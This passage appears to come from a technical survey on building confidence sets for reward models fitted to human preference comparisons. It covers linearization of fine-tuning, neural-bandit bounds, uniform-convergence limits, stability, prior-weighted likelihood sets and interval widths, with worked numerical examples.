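This slack grows with √N, while the advantage of the best fit over a coin toss grows with N. Apart from the small confidence term, the confidence set excludes the constant reward when

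N > A² / (4(log 2 − h)²),

where h is the average log-loss of the best fit. For h = 0.50, this is about 6.7A². With 62,000 comparisons, A can be as large as 96. A ball of that size is also too small to memorize random verdicts. The average margin by which any reward in it can favour the recorded choices is at most about A/√N, or 0.39, so its log-loss on them stays above roughly 0.52.

For a deep network, the result depends on how sensitive the model is to noise in its weights. If T is the trace of the Hessian of the average log-loss at ŵ, small noise raises the loss by about σ²T/2, and the best σ gives a slack of about D√(NT). Ju and colleagues' noise measurement on ResNet-18 implies that T is about 17,000. If a reward model were equally sensitive, the slack would stay below 12,000 nats only if D, measured across all layers together, were below 0.37. In their fine-tuning experiments, they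 searched over distance limits between 0.05 and 10 for the first layer alone.

Training only an adapter would help, because the noise would then affect only the adapter's weights and T would usually be smaller. Using layer norms instead of measured noise would require far more comparisons. In the five-layer example, the numerator of the middle term is about 3.5 million, and replacing A with that number would raise the requirement to more than 80 trillion comparisons.

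Collecting more comparisons may help less than these formulas suggest, since training on more data can move the weights further. The constant in A√N/2 is valid only if the reward is linear in its weights. A deep network is not, although it may be approximately linear if the weights stay close enough to w₀.

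## Does staying near the pretrained weights make the model linear?

Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. If fine-tuning stays within that distance, the small slack for linear rewards also applies to a deep network, even when training adjusts all 8 billion weights.

### Gradients as features

Let v = w − w₀ be the update to the pretrained weights. To first order, the fine-tuned reward is

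r_w(x, a) ≈ r_w₀(x, a) + ⟨∇r_w₀(x, a), v⟩.

The gradient ∇r_w₀(x, a) gives the rate at which a response's reward changes with each weight. It depends only on the pretrained model, so it serves as a feature vector with one entry per weight. As with a linear head, fitting v is then logistic regression on the differences z = ∇r_w₀(x, a) − ∇r_w₀(x, b), with the pretrained model's reward difference as a fixed offset. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) uses the same expansion for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

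The inner products ⟨z_i, z_j⟩ between all pairs of comparisons form an N × N matrix K, the neural tangent kernel. It determines how much a training step that fits one comparison also changes the model's predictions on the others. With 62,000 comparisons, K has at most 62,000 nonzero eigenvalues, whether the model has a million weights or 8 billion.

The choice of w₀ matters more for a reward model than for most networks because a reward model usually gets a new linear head. If that head starts at zero, the gradients of the reward with respect to the layers below it are all zero, and the expansion reduces to a linear head on frozen features. For the expansion to capture changes in those layers, the developer has to start from a nonzero head, such as one fitted on separate comparisons.

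### Effective dimension

An eigenvalue μ of K measures how strongly the comparisons vary along one direction of the update. If training adds a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance, least-squares fitting moves the weights a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the way to the unpenalized solution in that direction. The sum of these fractions is the effective dimension. Take a made-up spectrum with λ = 10:

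| Eigenvalue μ | Number of directions | Fraction μ/(μ + λ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.999 | 100 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 61,500 | 0.001 | 61 |

The effective dimension is 361, although the model may have billions of weights.

The slack depends on a related quantity, log det(I + K/λ), which is the sum of log(1 + μ/λ) over the eigenvalues. The normal-prior argument used for distance-based bounds adds the same amount of noise in every direction. Adding less noise where the comparisons determine the reward well, with covariance 4(λI + Σzzᵀ)⁻¹, gives a slack of

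ζ = λ‖v̂‖²/8 + ½ log det(I + K/λ) + log(1/δ),

where v̂ is the fitted update. The developer has to choose λ before seeing the verdicts but may look at the prompts and responses. In the example the log-determinant is 1,030. If the update has length 5, the three terms are 31, 515 and 3 nats, or about 550 in total, far below the limit of 12,000. The earlier formula A√N/2 gives about 2,500 nats here, because it uses only the length of the feature differences (about 4) and not their spectrum.

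Not every spectrum decays like this. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) notes that the effective dimension of a neural tangent kernel can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. If the same total were spread equally over all 62,000 eigenvalues, the effective dimension at λ = 10 would be about 38,000. Raising λ to 400 would still reduce the slack to about 2,500 nats, so for linear rewards a short update is enough even if the spectrum does not decay.

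### Confidence sets from neural bandits

Researchers first built confidence sets of this kind for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees feedback only on that choice. In *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, Zhou, Li and Gu (2019) introduced NeuralUCB, which fits a network to numerical rewards and picks the option with the highest upper confidence limit. This limit is the network's prediction plus a radius times √(gᵀZ⁻¹g/m), where g is the gradient for that option, m is the network's width and Z collects the gradients of earlier choices. Over T rounds, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option is of order d̃√T, up to logarithms, where d̃ is their version of the effective dimension. It equals log det(I + H/λ) divided by a logarithm, where H is the infinite-width kernel. They note that applying linear bandit results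 directly would put the number of weights into the bound and make it vacuous.

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, extend this to comparisons. They minimize the Bradley-Terry log-loss plus a penalty on the distance from the initial weights. In the notation used here, with z now divided by √m, their theorem bounds the error in the predicted reward difference for any pair by

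(κ√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(κλ) + 1) · √(zᵀV⁻¹z) + 2ε′.

- V is the sum of zzᵀ over past comparisons plus κλ times the identity matrix.
- d̃ is log det(I + H′/(κλ)), without the division by a logarithm, where H′ covers every pair the learner could have compared.
- B limits how far, in units of 1/√m, the weights must move to represent the true reward.
- ε′ is the linearization error.

Verma and colleagues point out that this theorem also bounds the error of a reward model for a language model. For the made-up spectrum, however, the bound is too large to be useful even with ε′ = 0. They assume rewards between −1 and 1, for which κ is 9.5. With κλ = 10 and only the recorded pairs counted in d̃, the first factor is more than 300. The root-mean-square of √(zᵀV⁻¹z) over the recorded comparisons is √(361/62,000), or 0.076. The bound for a typical recorded pair is therefore about 23, although no two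 rewards can differ by more than 2. Removing κ would reduce the bound to about 2.5, which is still more than 2.

Part of the problem probably comes from the proof. For linear logistic bandits, *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) lists a series of bounds that improve from κ√(dT) to √(dT) under an assumption about how varied the inputs are. The likelihood set with a slack of 550 nats does not use κ.

### How wide must the network be?

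The theory gets its linearity from width. At the start of training, the penalized loss in Verma and colleagues' setting is at most t/m after t comparisons. Training can only lower it, so the penalty alone is at most t/m, which gives

‖w − w₀‖ ≤ 2√(t/(mλ)).

In a wide network the weights hardly need to move, because many small changes add up to a large change in the output. The gradient then stays nearly constant, and the linearization error is at most of order

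ε′ = m^(−1/6) · √(log m) · L³ · (t/λ)^(2/3),

where L is the number of layers. (The paper prints the last exponent as 4/3, but inserting its own distance bound gives 2/3.)

With m = 4,096, L = 32, t = 62,000, λ = 1 and the unspecified constant set to 1, this bound is 37 million. The printed version gives 58 billion. Halving the bound requires a network 64 times as wide. Verma and colleagues require a width of order T¹⁴ to make the error negligible, or 10⁶⁷ for 62,000 comparisons, before counting the factors for depth. The corrected exponent lowers the required width to T¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁸.

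*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Park and Paik, 2025) trains the whole network but builds the confidence width from the last layer's features only. This reduces the requirement to T⁶, or about 6 × 10²⁸. The paper lists similar last-layer methods for numerical rewards that need only T³, which is still 2 × 10¹⁴.

The experiments do not test these theorems. Verma and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of width 50, recomputed the gradient features as the weights changed, and set the radius by hand. The theorems also assume random initial weights. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which applies this kind of uncertainty estimate to language-model preferences, says the theory mainly covers fully connected networks and has been partly extended to transformers. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), the support for linearizing pretrained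 language models is empirical.

### Measuring the error instead

A confidence set does not need a worst-case bound on the linearization error. The argument behind the slack works with a prior over linear rewards only, and the true reward need not be one of them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(r⋆) ≥ L_lin(v̂) − ζ,

where L_lin(v̂) is the log-likelihood of the first-order formula evaluated at the fine-tuned weights. A developer can compute this number. The set of rewards with log-likelihood of at least L_lin(v̂) − ζ excludes the constant reward if the linear formula beats a coin toss by more than ζ nats in total. With the made-up spectrum, that is 0.009 nats per comparison.

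Even a poor linear approximation could pass. Suppose the fine-tuned model is right on 80 per cent of pairs and the linear formula on 65 per cent, and each is well calibrated and equally confident on every pair. The formula's total log-likelihood is then about 2,800 nats higher than that of a coin toss.

The linear approximation can be accurate at the fine-tuned weights but inaccurate elsewhere in the ball, so the confidence set may still contain a network that memorizes the verdicts. The developer can rule this out by using the linear formula itself as the reward model and training v directly. The class is then exactly linear, so the developer has to ask whether it contains the true reward instead of how large the linearization error is.

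### Does language-model fine-tuning behave linearly?

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) reported the first broad test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 language tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class, and checked whether the first-order formula reproduced the change in the output and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Both held consistently on eight tasks. The threshold was lenient, since the linear formula only had to recover half of fine-tuning's improvement.

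Two of their findings count against linear reward models. First, the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and a classifier built on the kernel widened on five of the six sentence-pair tasks when the examples per class rose from 16 to 64. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it grew from 8 to 12 percentage points. This matters for reward models because they train on far more data.

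Linear behaviour also depended on phrasing the task as a fill-in-the-blank question that the pretrained model could already partly answer. With a new classification head instead, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was 3 points with a prompt. The theory excludes randomly initialized heads. Using the model's score for a fixed word as the reward would be closer to the fill-in-the-blank setup.

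Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning behaves linearly, low-rank adapters of sufficient rank have almost the same kernel. One factor of the adapter starts at zero, so only that factor matters to first order. Its gradient is a random projection of the full gradient, which roughly preserves inner products. In this regime, changing the rank changes the number of weights but hardly affects the effective dimension.

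A more recent test supports linearity less than its title suggests. For *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base with a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, and compared each one with a separately trained linear model. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the strongest penalty reduced the size of the update from 2.52 to 0.29, but the distance between the two models' outputs fell only from 2.79 to 1.71. If curvature alone caused that gap, it should have fallen by a factor of about 75, because second-order error shrinks with the square of the update's size. The two training runs may have ended at different weights, so the gap is not a clean measurement of curvature.

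Even under the strongest penalty, their predictions diverged by 0.32 nats. For scale, the best fit in the running example beats a coin toss by only 0.19 nats per comparison. The penalty had little effect on accuracy, which on SST-2 was 91.6 per cent without it, 93.0 with a weak one and 89.3 with the strongest. The paper's theorem covers squared loss, and its bound on the gap grows with training time.

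The work closest to reward models is by Sasaki and Sato, who took measurements on preference data for models of up to 9 billion parameters. More than 90 per cent of the entries in a typical gradient difference were near zero, which they attribute to words that the two responses share. After three epochs of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 pairs, a tenth of the pairs accounted for 52 per cent of the accumulated training weight. The linear theory predicts this concentration, but a nonlinear model could show it too, because the logistic loss gives little weight to any pair that the model already ranks confidently. The sparse gradients describe only the starting point, and Sasaki and Sato say that linearity is not guaranteed throughout DPO training.

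There seems to be no published comparison of a fine-tuned reward model with its own first-order approximation on the recorded pairs. Such a comparison would require one extra derivative calculation per response.

### What pretraining leaves to be learned

If fine-tuning is linear, the remaining question is whether a short update can reach the true reward. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, study this for noiseless linear regression with fewer examples than weights. Let θ_S be the pretrained weights and θ_T the true weights for the new task. Gradient descent ends at

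P_⊥θ_S + P_∥θ_T,

where P_∥ projects onto the directions that the training inputs span and P_⊥ onto the rest. Fine-tuning learns the true weights in the first group and keeps the pretrained ones in the second. The expected error on new data is therefore

‖Σ^(1/2) P_⊥(θ_T − θ_S)‖²,

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. Pretraining has to be right only where the new data give no information and new inputs still vary.

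The total distance between θ_S and θ_T is a poor guide to the error after fine-tuning. In their simulations with 1,000 features, two problems had the same distance but different error curves. When the pretrained weights were wrong only in the 50 directions of greatest variation, the error fell to zero well before 1,000 examples. When they were wrong only in the other directions, the error was lower with very few examples but fell much more slowly. On pairs of digit-recognition tasks with 15 training examples, a bound that separates the two kinds of direction predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.89, compared with 0.68 for the squared distance.

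The same distinction determines how large the ball around w₀ must be. In the made-up spectrum, suppose the true reward differences depart from the pretrained model's by a root-mean-square of 1. If the whole departure lies in the 100 strongest directions, an update of length 2.5 reproduces it. If 1 per cent of its squared size lies in the weakest directions, the update must have a length of about 250. With feature differences of length 4, A is then about 1,000, well above the earlier limit of 96 for excluding the constant reward with the A√N/2 slack. A small ball therefore contains the true reward only if the pretrained model is already nearly right in the directions that the comparisons barely measure.

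## Must the class be fixed before the data are seen?

The slack formulas assume that the developer chose the class without using the annotators' verdicts. Some obvious choices violate this assumption. A developer who restricts the weights to a small ball around the pretrained model might set the radius to the distance that training moved the weights, and one who trains an adapter might choose the rank that worked best. Both numbers depend on the verdicts.

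*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. An unknown rule maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, with arithmetic modulo 19. In the data, it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. One class contains the rules a₁x + a₀, and another contains the rules x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, including a rule that matches all three observations, but the matching rule in the first class maps 0 to 0 and the one in the second maps 0 to 9. The second class seems contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues took its leading terms from a cubic they had built to fit the data, but this can't be detected from the size of the class.

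Counting every class they could have picked in the same way shows the problem. For any three observed values, exactly one coefficient of x² gives a class with a perfect fit. The 19 possible coefficients give 19 classes of 361 rules each, or 6,859 rules in total, which is also the number of possible combinations of three values. A perfect fit was therefore certain, so it is no evidence for the rule.

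### The search class and the candidate class

A likelihood confidence set uses the class in two ways. Training searches the class for the best fit r̂, and the size of the class determines the slack, which is how far the likelihood of the true reward r⋆ may fall below that of r̂. The confidence set also takes its members from the class, so the class has to contain r⋆. Zhan and colleagues use one class for both purposes, but a developer can use a small search class and a larger candidate class. The slack is derived by comparing r⋆ with each member of the search class, and it is valid whether or not r⋆ is a member.

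If the developer chooses the search class after training, the slack can be far too small. In the extreme case, the class contains only r̂, so the logarithm of its size is zero and the slack is 3 nats at 95 per cent confidence. For the linear head in the running example, r⋆ typically falls about 2,000 nats short of r̂, so the set would almost never contain r⋆.

The standard fix is to list K search classes in advance and give each a share δ/K of the failure probability. The developer can then pick any of them after training, which adds log K nats to the slack. For the normal prior centred on the pretrained weights, only the noise level σ needs such a list, because the slack formula already holds for any distance between the trained and pretrained weights. If each value of σ is 10 per cent larger than the one before, a list spanning a factor of 100,000 has 122 values and adds 4.8 nats. The best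 σ may lie between two listed values, but for the linear head this adds at most 11 nats to a slack of about 2,500.

Choosing a rank also adds little to the slack. If rank r gets the share δ/(r(r + 1)), the shares of all possible ranks add up to δ, and choosing rank 16 adds 5.6 nats. Choosing which of the 224 weight matrices to adapt adds at most 155 nats. The learning rate and the stopping time add nothing, because the slack covers every member of the search class regardless of how training found it. These amounts are negligible compared with what the adapter weights themselves add.

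No list of this kind corrects for choosing the candidate class from the data. Suppose two rewards agree on every recorded response and differ elsewhere, and only one of them lies within distance 1 of the pretrained model. Both give the verdicts the same probabilities, so any rule that picks a radius from the verdicts picks the same radius whichever reward is true. If it picks 1, the set excludes the more distant reward even when that reward is the true one. The developer therefore has to assume a radius on grounds other than the verdicts. A large radius does not increase the slack, but it lets more rewards into the set, possibly including some that memorize the verdicts.

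### Comparisons in the pretraining data

The starting weights w₀ must also be independent of the verdicts. If a developer starts from a reward model already trained on the same comparisons, further training may barely change the weights. The measured distance is then close to zero and the slack is close to 3 nats, the value for a class with only one member.

The class must be fixed before the annotators' verdicts are seen, but it can depend on the prompts and responses. The slack argument treats the prompts and responses as fixed and averages over the verdicts the annotators might have given, so w₀ can be a model that was trained on all the texts. It can't be a model fine-tuned on only the preferred responses, because that selection reveals the verdicts.

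Partial overlap increases the slack by a limited amount. If w₀ depends on at most m of the verdicts, there are at most 2^m possible starting points, and a union bound over them adds m·log 2 nats. In the running example, an overlap of 5 per cent is 3,100 comparisons, which adds about 2,100 nats. This nearly doubles the slack of the linear head but keeps it well below the limit of 12,000. A developer who knows which comparisons overlap can drop them.

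The safest approach is to collect the verdicts after the pretrained weights are final. A developer using older comparisons can search for them in the pretraining corpus, if it is available. Membership inference tests, which try to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given example, are less reliable. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) report in *Tuning without Peeking* that models trained with their method resisted such tests, while conventionally fine-tuned models of equal performance did not. A negative result therefore does not rule out that a model was trained on the data.

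A more direct test would be to ask new annotators from the same population to judge some of the old pairs again. Where the old and new verdicts differ, an independent model should match the old one half the time. If annotators choose the better response four times in five, about 32 per cent of repeated verdicts will differ. Repeating 1,000 pairs then measures the model's agreement with the old verdicts, where the two differ, to within 5.5 percentage points, which is enough to reveal heavy overlap. But an overlap of 5 per cent would raise agreement by at most 2.5 points, and a margin of error that small requires about 4,800 repeated pairs.

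### Everything gradient descent can reach

"Whatever training reaches" can be made into a legitimate search class. For fixed texts and a fixed random seed, training is a function of the verdicts, so the class can consist of its outputs for every possible list of verdicts. With 62,000 comparisons, the class has at most 2^62,000 members. This gives a slack of about 43,000 nats, which is so large that a constant reward always stays in the confidence set.

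Most of those lists of verdicts are very improbable, so a developer might hope to count only the outputs for typical data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) studied the limits of that idea in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to expected error for every function in a class at once. Most risk bounds for deep networks rely on it.

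Their first finding is that the trained weights end up further from the initial weights as the number of training examples m grows. They trained five-layer networks to classify handwritten digits, stopping when the network classified 99 per cent of the training images correctly by a fixed margin, and the distance grew at least as fast as m^0.4. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but two well-known norm-based bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Moving the centre of the ball would not help much, because networks trained on two independent datasets from the same initial weights also ended up further apart as m grew. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

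If fine-tuned reward models moved at the same rate, the slack of a linear reward under the normal prior would grow as N^0.9 instead of √N, almost as fast as the limit from the constant-reward test. Halving the slack relative to that limit would take about 1,000 times as many comparisons. But the digit networks started from random weights and fitted nearly noiseless labels, so the exponent may be quite different for preference data.

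Their second finding is a theorem about a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part, which determines the label, and a noise part with D random coordinates, where D is much larger than m. One pass of gradient descent from zero adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The signal then contributes +4 to the score of the correct label on every input. The weights also contain a copy of each training input's noise, which adds about 32 to the correct label's score on that input. On a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right.

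If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training input, the signal still contributes +4 but the noise contributes −32, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset is as probable as the original, so it cannot be excluded as atypical. A uniform convergence bound must therefore cover this classifier on this dataset, where the training error is 1 and the expected error is at most a tiny ε. This makes the bound at least 1 − ε, even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent reaches on typical data, all with expected error below ε. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained two-layer network that separates points on two concentric spheres.

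The theorem rules out useful two-sided bounds in these settings, which limit the gap between training and expected error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds also fail there. Their results do not cover training with explicit regularization such as weight decay, or bounds that only limit how far expected error exceeds training error.

That last exception matters for confidence sets because the slack only has to limit how much better than r⋆ a wrong reward can fit the data. The classifier in the counterexample fits the reversed dataset badly, so a likelihood set built from that dataset would exclude it. The theorem therefore does not imply that the slack must be large. However, it shows that a model with almost no test error can be wrong on a whole family of inputs, and a policy optimized against a reward model might find such inputs.

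### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, also note that the direction of the gap between training and expected error matters, because a function with low expected error and high training error is not a concern. If an algorithm works, a one-sided bound over its typical outputs always exists, but proving it may require already knowing that the algorithm works.

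One-sided bounds can fail for larger classes. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro conjectured that in a regression problem with many irrelevant features, the one-sided gap over a ball of weight vectors grows without limit, even though the shortest vector with zero training error predicts almost as well as possible. Ebtekar and colleagues proved this. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) adapts the reversal argument to one-sided bounds.

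Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro avoid the problem by considering only weight vectors with zero training error. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this to general linear regression with normally distributed features. They prove that every weight vector of length at most B that fits n examples perfectly has an expected squared error of at most about B² times the average squared length of the features, divided by n. A likelihood set similarly keeps only rewards that fit well. But the theorem does not apply to the running example, where the best fit has a log-loss of 0.50 and a perfect fit would mean memorizing the annotators' mistakes.

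Another reply is to bound the gap between expected and training error for a simpler substitute for the trained model. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the trained model's gap into the substitute's gap and the differences in error between the two models on training data and on new data. In one example, inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier errs only on strings whose exact opposite was in the training set. The substitute averages over classifiers trained with the first k bits of every training string redrawn at random. For 62,000 strings of 100 bits, redrawing 25 bits reduces their bound on the gap to about 0.03. But a substitute has to suit the problem, and they do not construct one for a large network. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) analyses the two-sphere example using an explicit formula for the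 trained network.

### Training on a few hundred comparison outcomes

The count of 2^62,000 outputs assumes that training can respond to every verdict separately. Labiad and colleagues limit what the optimizer sees. Their method, BBoxER, starts from a random seed and repeats three steps:

1. The optimizer proposes a modified model, for instance one with a particular low-rank update.
2. A program compares this model with earlier ones on the whole dataset.
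3. The optimizer receives only the outcome, such as which of two models did better, and uses it to make the next proposal.

After b two-way comparisons of this kind, there are at most 2^b possible final models, however many weights the method changes. The final model depends only on the seed and the outcomes, so in principle a developer could list all the possible models before collecting any data.

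For errors between 0 and 1, Labiad and colleagues combine this count with Hoeffding's inequality. With s examples, measured and expected error differ by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

b ≤ (log δ + 2sε²)/log 2 − 1.

For 62,000 examples, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the optimizer can make 441 such comparisons, which gives a search class of 2^441 models. A confidence set built from this class has a slack of about 309 nats. It excludes a constant reward if the final model beats a coin toss by just 0.005 nats per annotator's verdict.

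It is unknown how much a reward model can gain from 441 outcomes. Labiad and colleagues report that a few hundred model evaluations consistently improved the results of language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems. They propose the method as an addition to gradient-based training. If that earlier training used the same comparisons, the starting point already depends on the verdicts, and the count of outcomes no longer covers all of that dependence.

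### Algorithmic stability

Stability arguments do not depend on the size of the model class. A training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the resulting model's loss on any input by at most a small amount β. A stable algorithm therefore has to rely on patterns that many examples share, rather than fitting each example individually. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest stability as an alternative to uniform convergence.

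Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to policies in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They bound the trained policy's shortfall at order 1/√n, up to logarithms, where n is the number of training prompts. T steps of gradient ascent add a term of order T^(−1/4). Stochastic gradient ascent instead adds a term of order T^(−1/8), so halving that term takes 256 times as many steps. They assume that the reward is linear in fixed features and that the part of the feature space the prompts miss shrinks as n grows. They also assume that training has access to the true rewards, so the theorem leaves out the error from learning a reward model from comparisons.

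For the reward model itself, stability can provide the slack. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no reward has a lower expected log-loss than r⋆. So if r̂ fits the training data better than r⋆, the difference comes from chance and from the gap between the training and expected loss of r̂, which stability limits. If the reward is linear with feature differences of length at most Z, and training adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖v‖² on the update to the average log-loss, then replacing one comparison moves the fitted weights by at most 2Z/(λN). The loss on any one comparison then changes by at most β ≤ 2Z²/(λN). On average over datasets, the total log-likelihood of r⋆ on the N training comparisons is therefore at most 2Z²/λ nats below that of r̂.

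A stronger penalty reduces this number but makes the fit worse. For the linear head, the shortfall and the worst-case loss of fit add up to about 10,000 nats at the best λ, compared with 2,500 for the normal prior. A guarantee with 95 per cent confidence would need further terms. The calculation also assumes that the loss is convex, which is not true when fine-tuning a deep network.

### Weighting rewards by a prior

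A mixture-likelihood set replaces the best fit with an average over a prior μ on rewards, which the developer chooses before seeing the verdicts. The slack under the normal prior already relies on such an average. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, derive the set from the ratio

Q = (average of p_r(y) over rewards r drawn from μ) / p_r⋆(y),

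where y is the full list of verdicts and p_r(y) is the probability that reward r gives to it. The expected value of Q follows in three steps.

1. Multiply Q by p_r⋆(y), the true probability of y, and add up over all possible lists.
2. The denominator cancels, leaving the sum over y of the average of p_r(y).
3. Exchange the sum and the average. For each r, the probabilities p_r(y) add up to 1, so their average over μ is also 1.

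Since Q is never negative, Markov's inequality says that it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, the set

{ r : L(r) ≥ log(average of e^L over μ) − log(1/δ) }

contains r⋆ with probability at least 1 − δ, provided r⋆ is in the candidate class.

These steps hold wherever μ puts its weight. A prior centred on a poor pretrained model still gives a valid set, but the set is wide because the average likelihood is low. With the made-up spectrum from the linearized model and λ = 10, an update of length 5 gives a slack of about 550 nats. If the pretrained model is worse and the best fit lies at distance 50, the slack is about 3,600 nats. At distance 100 it is about 13,000, which exceeds the 12,000-nat limit, so the set again includes the constant reward.

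Kirschner and colleagues also describe the set in Bayesian terms, as every reward whose posterior density is at least δ times its prior density. At δ = 0.05, it excludes a reward if the data have made it less than a twentieth as plausible as before. This differs from a Bayesian credible region, which contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability and generally lacks the guarantee.

A prior can also spread its weight over many ranks and noise levels. The average likelihood is at least the contribution of the best combination, so the set is never larger than the one from a list with the same weights, and the developer does not have to choose one combination. The code-length slack for compressed updates is the case where a reward with a b-bit description has prior weight 2^(−b). The average cannot be computed exactly for a model with billions of parameters, but replacing it with any lower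 bound preserves the guarantee and makes the set wider.

The prior can change during training. In the sequential version, a model predicts each verdict using only the earlier ones, and the sum of its log-probabilities replaces the logarithm of the average. The same argument applies to each verdict in turn, and Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's to sequences, makes the guarantee hold after any number of comparisons. The developer can change the rank, the learning rate or the architecture between predictions without adding a term to the slack.

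In practice, one trains the model for one pass and records the log-loss on each batch before updating on it. If that loss averages 0.55 while the best fit to all the data has 0.50, the slack is about 3,100 nats. A measured loss can give a much smaller slack than a worst-case theorem. For logistic regression, Kirschner and colleagues quote a bound on the difference between the two losses that would put the slack of the linear head at about 206,000 nats.

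The candidate class still has to be small. Any reward in the class that memorizes the verdicts fits them better than the sequential predictions do, so it stays in the confidence set.

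## How wide are the intervals for new responses?

Even if a confidence set excludes the constant reward, it may not show which of two responses is better. Each reward in the set predicts a difference between the two, and these predictions form an interval. If the interval extends far on both sides of zero, the developer has learned almost nothing about this pair from the comparisons.

### The interval for one pair

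For a linear head, the interval has a simple formula. Near the best fit θ̂, the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic:

L(θ̂) − L(θ) ≈ ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂), where H = Σ wᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Here zᵢ is the feature difference of comparison i, and wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is its logistic weight, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the verdict. The weight is 0.25 for a pair that the model considers even and 0.16 for one on which it gives four-to-one odds. With a slack of ζ, the confidence set is the ellipsoid in which (θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) is at most 2ζ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the predicted difference for a new pair with feature difference z can then deviate from the best fit's prediction by at most

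half-width = √(2ζ) · √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The second factor is the usual standard error of the prediction. Its typical size follows from the definition of H. The sum of wᵢ·zᵢᵀH⁻¹zᵢ over the recorded comparisons is the trace of H⁻¹H, which is the number of features d. If w is the average weight, zᵀH⁻¹z is therefore about d/(Nw) for a typical recorded pair. At half a nat per weight, the classical large-sample slack, 2ζ equals d, and

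half-width ≈ √d · √(d/(Nw)) = d/√(Nw).

With d = 4,096, N = 62,000 and w = 0.2, the half-width is about 37 log-odds units. The rewards in the running example lie between −10 and 10, so two rewards can differ by at most 20. For a typical pair, even one that annotators have already judged, the ellipsoid therefore excludes none of the possible differences.

This same set easily excludes the constant reward. Rewards in it differ from the best fit by a root-mean-square of at most 0.57 over all the recorded comparisons. But the interval for a pair depends on the reward in the set that differs most from the best fit on that pair, and that reward's whole deviation can lie in one direction of the feature space. Because the space has 4,096 directions, the interval is √4,096 = 64 times as wide as the root-mean-square.

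A half-width of 1 would be useful: if the best fit gives four-to-one odds, the probability of the preferred response would lie between 60 and 92 per cent. Reaching that half-width with 62,000 comparisons requires an effective dimension of about 110. With all 4,096 features, it would take 84 million comparisons. For the linearized model, the half-width is about 6, assuming the made-up spectrum with an effective dimension of 361, a slack of 550 nats and updates no longer than 5.

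### Pairs chosen in advance

The factor of 64 arises because the interval has to hold for every pair at once. If the developer picks a single pair without looking at the verdicts, the ordinary 95 per cent interval applies, with a half-width of 1.96 standard errors, or 1.1 log-odds units here. Its slack in log-likelihood is 1.9 nats, however many features the model has.

A pointwise interval does not cover a policy search, which favours responses whose scores under r̂ are too high by mistake.

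Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score, is an intermediate case. The developer can draw the responses before fitting the reward model, pair each with a fixed alternative, and divide the failure probability among the pairs. For a million pairs, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 5.45 and the half-width to about 3.1, provided the normal approximation holds that far into the tails. Because the responses must come from a list, the intervals are about 12 times narrower than with the full ellipsoid.

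### The average reward of a policy

A developer usually cares about a policy's average reward, not about single responses. If m is again the policy's average features minus those of the reference policy, the half-width for the difference in average reward is √(2ζ)·√(mᵀH⁻¹m). This is never larger than the average of the half-widths for the individual pairs, and it can be far smaller because errors in different directions cancel.

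Suppose a policy answers each recorded prompt with whichever of the two recorded responses r̂ scores higher, and a reference policy picks one of the two at random. If r̂ gives four-to-one odds on every pair, the higher-scoring response leads by 1.39, and the estimated improvement is half of that, 0.69. With w = 0.16, the score gaps under any reward in the confidence set differ from those under r̂ by a root-mean-square of at most 0.64 on the recorded pairs, so the improvement differs from the estimate by at most half of this, 0.32. The interval for the true improvement is therefore 0.37 to 1.01, even though the interval for a typical pair covers every possible value.

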